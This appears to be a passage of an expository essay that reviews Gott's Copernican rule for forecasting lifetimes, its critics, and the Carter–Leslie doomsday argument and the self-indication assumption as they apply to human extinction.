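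Balbi and Grimaldi (2024), in *Technosignatures longevity and Lindy's law*, apply this family to signals from alien technology. Lindy's law is the idea that a thing's remaining life expectancy grows in proportion to its age. If "expectancy" means the average, α must be greater than 2, which excludes Gott's rule because its average future is infinite. If it means the median, any α above 1 will do. Balbi and Grimaldi also find Caves's length bias, because the chance of detecting a signal is proportional to how long it lasts if signals start at a steady rate. With α at 3 and a minimum duration of one year, 95 per cent of all signals last less than about 4.5 years, but 95 per cent of detected signals last less than 20 years. *Projections of Earth's Technosphere* (2026) draws on this power law in a study of civilisations that collapse and recover. Both works assume the power law, since nobody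 has yet detected such a signal.

Recent work on other lifetimes gives exponents well away from 2. *Planar Three-Body Problem* (2026) studies three bodies that move under one another's gravity until the system breaks up. It uses Kepler's third law to argue for an exponent of 5/3 for the longest-lived systems, which would give an old system a 63 per cent chance of doubling its age. In the simulations of *Maximally chaotic competition for attention in the cultural domain* (2026), the time that items spend on a popularity chart has an exponent of about 4 when culture changes quickly, so the chance of doubling is about one in eight. When culture changes more slowly, the lifetimes are closer to log-normal, meaning their logarithms follow a bell curve.

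*Not All Memories Age the Same* (2026) reports observed lifetimes for facts in knowledge graphs, which are databases of linked statements. Over most of the observed range, older facts were less likely to be superseded by newer ones. A log-normal curve fitted these lifetimes better than the Weibull curve, a standard alternative. The paper explains that the data mix facts with different typical lifetimes, like the flimsy and sturdy walls. Greater age is a good sign for these facts, but a log-normal curve has its own time scale, so no single multiple of age works as a forecast for all of them.

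### Forecasts from complete ignorance

The philosopher Elliott Sober thinks that a forecaster without such data should make no prediction. Monton and Kierland quote his advice to "go out and get some", and answer that Gott's rule is meant for use before the data have been collected. They imagine Sober in front of two geysers, one of which has been erupting for seconds and the other for millions of years. On his view, he should be no more surprised to see the old one stop than the new one. They find this hard to accept, though they do not call it irrational.

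Benétreau-Dupin (2018), in *Blurring Out Cosmic Puzzles*, agrees with Sober for a different reason. He objects that the 1/T prior turns a lack of knowledge into a precise forecast. In his view, an ignorant forecaster should hold a set of priors, update each separately, and assert only what follows from all of them. His set contains the power laws with exponents greater than 1, and he uses Buch's update. He says that the 95 per cent upper limit on the total lifetime grows without bound as the exponent approaches 1, so the set yields no prediction.

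The algebra does not support this for the set he chose. With exponent γ, Buch's update puts the 95 per cent upper limit on the total at 20^(1/γ) times the present age. The multiple approaches 20 as γ approaches 1 and is lower for every larger γ. Under every prior in the set, the total therefore has at least a 95 per cent chance of being less than 20 times the present age, so the set does give a prediction. His conclusion does hold under Caves's update, where the limit is 20^(1/(γ−1)) times the present age. That multiple is 20 when γ is 2, 400 when it is 1.5, and about ten trillion when it is 1.1.

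Even then, the power-law priors all make an older geyser more likely than a younger one to last another hour. But Benétreau-Dupin allows any prior that falls steadily towards zero, including the right-hand half of a bell curve. On Caves's update, a half-bell prior makes the older geyser less likely to last the hour. A forecaster who holds both kinds of prior therefore cannot say which geyser is more likely to last the hour.

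## What the criticism means for predictions of human extinction

Gott's best-known forecast is about the human species, which he takes to be 200,000 years old. His rule gives a 95 per cent chance that humans will die out between about 5,100 years from now (that age divided by 39) and 7.8 million years from now (that age multiplied by 39). Adding the 200,000 years already past gives the total lifespan of 0.2 to 8 million years that Gott published in *Nature*.

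Gott's formula puts the chance of human extinction in the next 1,000 years at only about 0.5 per cent. He still took it as a warning, because the human spaceflight programme is much younger than the species. The programme was 45 years old, so under the formula it had only an even chance of lasting another 45. If it ended before anyone had settled another planet, humans would be stranded on Earth with the diseases, climate changes and other disasters that usually wipe out mammal species. He urged setting up a self-supporting colony on Mars within those 45 years.

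### Counting births instead of years

The human population has grown so much that a typical human lived far later than a typical moment in human history. Olum (2000), in *The doomsday argument and the number of possible observers*, notes that about a tenth of all humans ever born are alive today. A century, by comparison, is only 0.05 per cent of a human history of 200,000 years.

In *The Doomsday Argument*, Bostrom applies Gott's rule with a "population clock" that advances by one unit at each birth. About 60 billion people have been born so far, so the 95 per cent interval runs from 1.5 billion to 2.3 trillion more births. Turning births into years requires a guess about future population. Bostrom supposes that it levels off at 12 billion people who live for 80 years each, which means 150 million births a year. The rule gives a 75 per cent chance of fewer than 180 billion further births,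 and at that rate 180 billion births take 1,200 years.

The rule gives a 75 per cent chance of extinction within 1,200 years if the forecaster counts births, and a 0.6 per cent chance if she counts years. The size of this difference depends on her guess about the future population. If the population fell drastically, the same number of births could be spread over millions of years.

The two counts conflict because one assumes that our position is uniformly distributed over years and the other assumes that it is uniformly distributed over births. Sober points out in *An Empirical Critique of Two Versions of the Doomsday Argument* that both assumptions can hold only if the birth rate is constant throughout human history. Gott's premise that we are not special does not determine whether we should be typical among moments or among people.

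The forum post *Using the Copernican mediocrity principle to estimate the timing of AI arrival* has the same problem. It gives even odds of "Strong AI" by 2080 when it counts years of research since 1950, but by 2020 when it counts the growing volume of research.

### One species, whose age we know

If observers looked at many intelligent species, each at a random moment, Gott's interval would be right for 95 per cent of them, which is the average accuracy Caves proved. But the forecast for humans concerns one species whose age we know, so it depends on the prior. Gott's numbers follow only if the risk of extinction is now about one in 200,000 a year and will halve by the time the species is twice as old.

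Olum sees no reason to expect this, because many of the things that might destroy us have little to do with how long we have existed. He thinks the danger comes now, while humans have the technology to destroy themselves and lack good safeguards, and that it doesn't matter how many people lived before they acquired it. He thinks a sensible forecast has two peaks, unlike Gott's smooth curve, because humans may die out or lose their technology fairly soon, but if they don't, they may well colonise the galaxy and last a very long time.

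Bostrom uses the example of a plot to blow up Stonehenge to argue that we should not rely on Gott's rule when we have other relevant information. A conspirator who has the explosives and plans to attack tonight should not use the rule to estimate the monument's chance of survival. Gott could restrict the rule to cases where we have no such information, but then he could not apply it to humans, because we have plenty of information about our own chances.

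Gott replies that nobody has data on how long other intelligent species last, and that any personal prior would rest on "speculation alone". He is right that the data are missing, but people still know something about asteroids and nuclear weapons, and a prior of 1/T leaves out all of that knowledge.

Sober goes further and treats the random-moment premise as a factual claim that needs testing. He thinks Gott's tests are too easy, like checking whether a coin is fair by seeing if a hundred tosses produce between 1 and 99 heads. A harder test would use the rule's more specific predictions. For example, the rule implies that among barriers governments have built to divide people of one culture, one in forty of those that reach the age of eight last more than another 312 years. Sober doubts this, though he offers no count.

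For species, Sober does have some evidence. The biologist Leigh Van Valen argued in 1973 that, within a given group of organisms, a genus or family's risk of extinction does not depend on how long it has existed. Gott's rule, by contrast, implies that older species are safer. Sober concedes that genera and families are not species, so Van Valen's work doesn't refute the rule, but it does show that biologists can investigate the question instead of assuming an answer.

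Monton and Kierland, who answered Sober with the example of the young geyser and the old one, anticipate his defence that, for all the visitor knows, most of the park's geysers started together long ago and are now stopping, so the old one's end would be unremarkable. They reply that this is only one possibility, and that it seems more likely that the old geyser's end would be a surprise. This appeal to intuition is fairly persuasive for a visitor who knows nothing about geysers, but it is little help with humans, about whom the forecaster knows a good deal.

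Gott also assumes that the human race will not last forever. Monton and Roush (2001), in *Gott's Doomsday Argument*, object that he has no right to assume this. His calculation depends on it because he treats the present age, as a fraction of the total duration, as equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. If the total duration is infinite, that fraction is zero at every age. Anyone who gives an endless future more than a 2.5 per cent chance must therefore reject his upper limit of 7.8 million years.

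Gott's 2007 paper answers this with the example of the musical *Cats*. If *Cats* ran forever, nearly everyone who ever saw it would see it when it was almost as old as the universe. Audiences in 1993 saw it when it was much younger, which would make them very special. But this argument treats a theatregoer as a random pick from everyone who will ever see the show, so it will not persuade someone who rejects that kind of premise. Monton changed his mind about the rule, and in a note of January 2005 he called Gott's argument "mostly right", provided that the forecaster has no other information.

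### The comparison with other mammals

Gott thinks it important that his forecast resembles the record of other species. *Homo erectus* lasted 1.6 million years and the Neanderthals 300,000, both within his range for our total. He also puts the average life of a mammal species at 2 million years, with lifetimes distributed exponentially. From that he calculates a 95 per cent interval of 50,000 to 7.4 million years for how much longer a random mammal species will last, and he calls the similarity to his interval for humans "sobering".

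The upper limits are close, but the forecasts between them are not:

| Humans last at least another | Gott's rule | Gott's mammal figures |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 years | 95% | 99.5% |
| 200,000 years | 50% | 90% |
| 1 million years | 17% | 61% |
| 2 million years | 9% | 37% |
| 7.8 million years | 2.5% | 2% |

The match between the upper limits is also a coincidence that depends on our species' present age. Gott's interval grows with a species' age, whereas the mammal interval stays the same because it assumes an exponential distribution. For a species 2 million years old, Gott's upper limit would be 78 million years, while the mammal figure would still be 7.4 million.

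The prediction that Gott's rule gives for human extinction agrees with mammal records. If those records are a good guide to the human future, Gott's own concession means that a forecaster should use them instead of the rule. They may be a poor guide, because no other mammal builds weapons or spacecraft, in which case the agreement doesn't support the rule.

### The Carter–Leslie argument

A different argument starts from whatever probabilities a person already gives to human extinction and shifts them towards an earlier end, so the complaint that Gott left out the prior does not apply to it. The physicist Brandon Carter thought of it first but did not publish it, and Leslie, the philosopher whose urns Gott borrowed, developed it at length.

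Bostrom illustrates it with two hypotheses. Either 200 billion humans will ever live, or 200 trillion will. Suppose that the evidence about wars, asteroids and so on leads you to give the smaller total a probability of 5 per cent. You then take into account that you are roughly the 60 billionth human. If you can reason as though you were a random pick from all humans, the chance of having exactly that birth rank is one in 200 billion on the first hypothesis and one in 200 trillion on the second. The evidence therefore favours the smaller total by 1,000 to 1:

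(0.05 × 1,000) / (0.05 × 1,000 + 0.95) = 0.98

The probability of the smaller total has risen from 5 to about 98 per cent. The objection that Gott ignored the prior does not apply here, because this calculation starts from a prior of 5 per cent. A different prior gives a different result, but the probability of the smaller total always rises. Someone who started at one in a million would end at about one in a thousand, and could remain confident of a long future. Leslie stressed this, and hoped that the argument would persuade people to take more care over the risks.

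Gott's rule can also make people more optimistic about human survival. Monton and Kierland imagine people who see almost no hope of intelligent life lasting for a million years. The rule gives our species a 20 per cent chance of lasting a million years in total, so it would raise their estimate, whereas the Carter–Leslie argument could only lower it.

The doomsday argument needs the premise that you should reason as though you were a random sample from all observers, which Bostrom calls the self-sampling assumption. Sober rejects this assumption for the same reason he rejects Gott's: no process drew him at random from all the people who will ever live. Bostrom and Ćirković reply in *The Doomsday Argument and the Self-Indication Assumption* that nobody is proposing such a process, "some kind of stochastic time-traveling stork", and that the assumption is advice about how to assign probabilities.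 This answers Sober's objection, but the advice still needs a defence, and Bostrom himself thinks the doomsday argument fails.

### Whether existing is evidence

Olum accepts the self-sampling assumption but tries to cancel its effect with the self-indication assumption, which holds that your own existence favours hypotheses on which more observers exist. If 200 trillion people will live instead of 200 billion, there are 1,000 times as many chances for you to be one of them. In Bostrom's example, this cuts the probability of the smaller total from 5 per cent to about 0.005 per cent. Your birth rank then favours the smaller total by 1,000 to 1, which returns its probability to exactly 5 per cent.

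This is Caves's cancellation with people in place of years. His factor T is easier to justify than the factor for people, because a tourist can arrive too early to see a wall, but nobody can observe that they have not yet been born. Olum himself says that the factor for time needs no complicated defence, and he devotes most of his paper to defending the one for people.

Olum imagines that God tosses a fair coin and creates ten people if it lands heads or a thousand if it lands tails, each in a numbered room. You find that you are in one of the first ten rooms. Leslie and Bostrom would start with even odds and become 99 per cent confident of heads after learning this. Olum would start 99 per cent confident of tails, because a thousand possible people would be right to believe in tails and only ten would be right to believe in heads. He would return to even odds after seeing the room number.

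Everyone agrees that Olum's answer is correct if an experimenter picks the ten or the thousand at random from a huge pool of volunteers, because your being picked is evidence for the thousand. Everyone also agrees that Leslie's answer is correct if the experimenter has guaranteed you a place however the coin lands. Olum argues that creation resembles the random draw, because a guarantee can cover at most ten people and the other 990 would have to reason differently. This is a good argument if people who never exist are like volunteers who were not picked, but his opponents deny this.

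He also emphasises a strange consequence of the doomsday argument that Bostrom had pointed out. Suppose that a nearby star has a 90 per cent chance of exploding, and that humans firmly resolve to colonise space if it does and not otherwise. An explosion would then lead to an enormous future population, which would make us unusually early among all humans who ever live. The doomsday argument therefore implies that the resolution makes the explosion unlikely, even if the star has already exploded and its light has yet to reach us.

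The self-indication assumption has strange consequences too. Bostrom and Ćirković describe a "presumptuous philosopher" who meets physicists preparing to test two equally plausible theories of the universe. One theory implies a trillion times as many observers as the other, so the philosopher tells them the experiment is unnecessary. Olum accepts that the philosopher would be right if the theories were equally plausible before anyone counted observers. But he suggests that they might not be, because a theory may become less credible in proportion to the size of the universe it proposes.

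Bostrom and Ćirković then change the example so that both universes are the same size but one is more crowded, which means a penalty on size no longer helps. The philosopher bets on the crowded universe, loses $10,000 when the experiment favours the other, and happily bets again, because a one-in-a-million chance of error is too large for the test to overturn odds of a trillion to one. They conclude that the philosopher is being foolish, and that Olum's solution to the doomsday argument is no better than the argument itself.

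Part of the later dispute concerns birth rank. The presumptuous philosopher does not know his rank among all observers, so he has no doomsday shift to offset his preference for universes with many observers. Monton (2002), in *The Doomsday Argument Without Knowledge of Birth Rank*, claims that the doomsday argument works even for someone who doesn't know their rank, which would support the self-indication reply. Bradley (2005), in *No doomsday argument without knowledge of birth rank*, defends Bostrom and argues that Monton's construction fails.

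Neither accepting nor rejecting the self-indication assumption supports Gott's interval. A forecaster who accepts it keeps the prior she had, while one who rejects it may have to shift her prior towards an earlier end. Even then, she would have to start with Gott's prior to get his interval of 5,100 years to 7.8 million years. Bostrom and Ćirković argue that she can reject both the assumption and the doomsday shift, because the shift depends on which observers she counts herself among, and she is free to choose a narrower group than everyone who will ever live.
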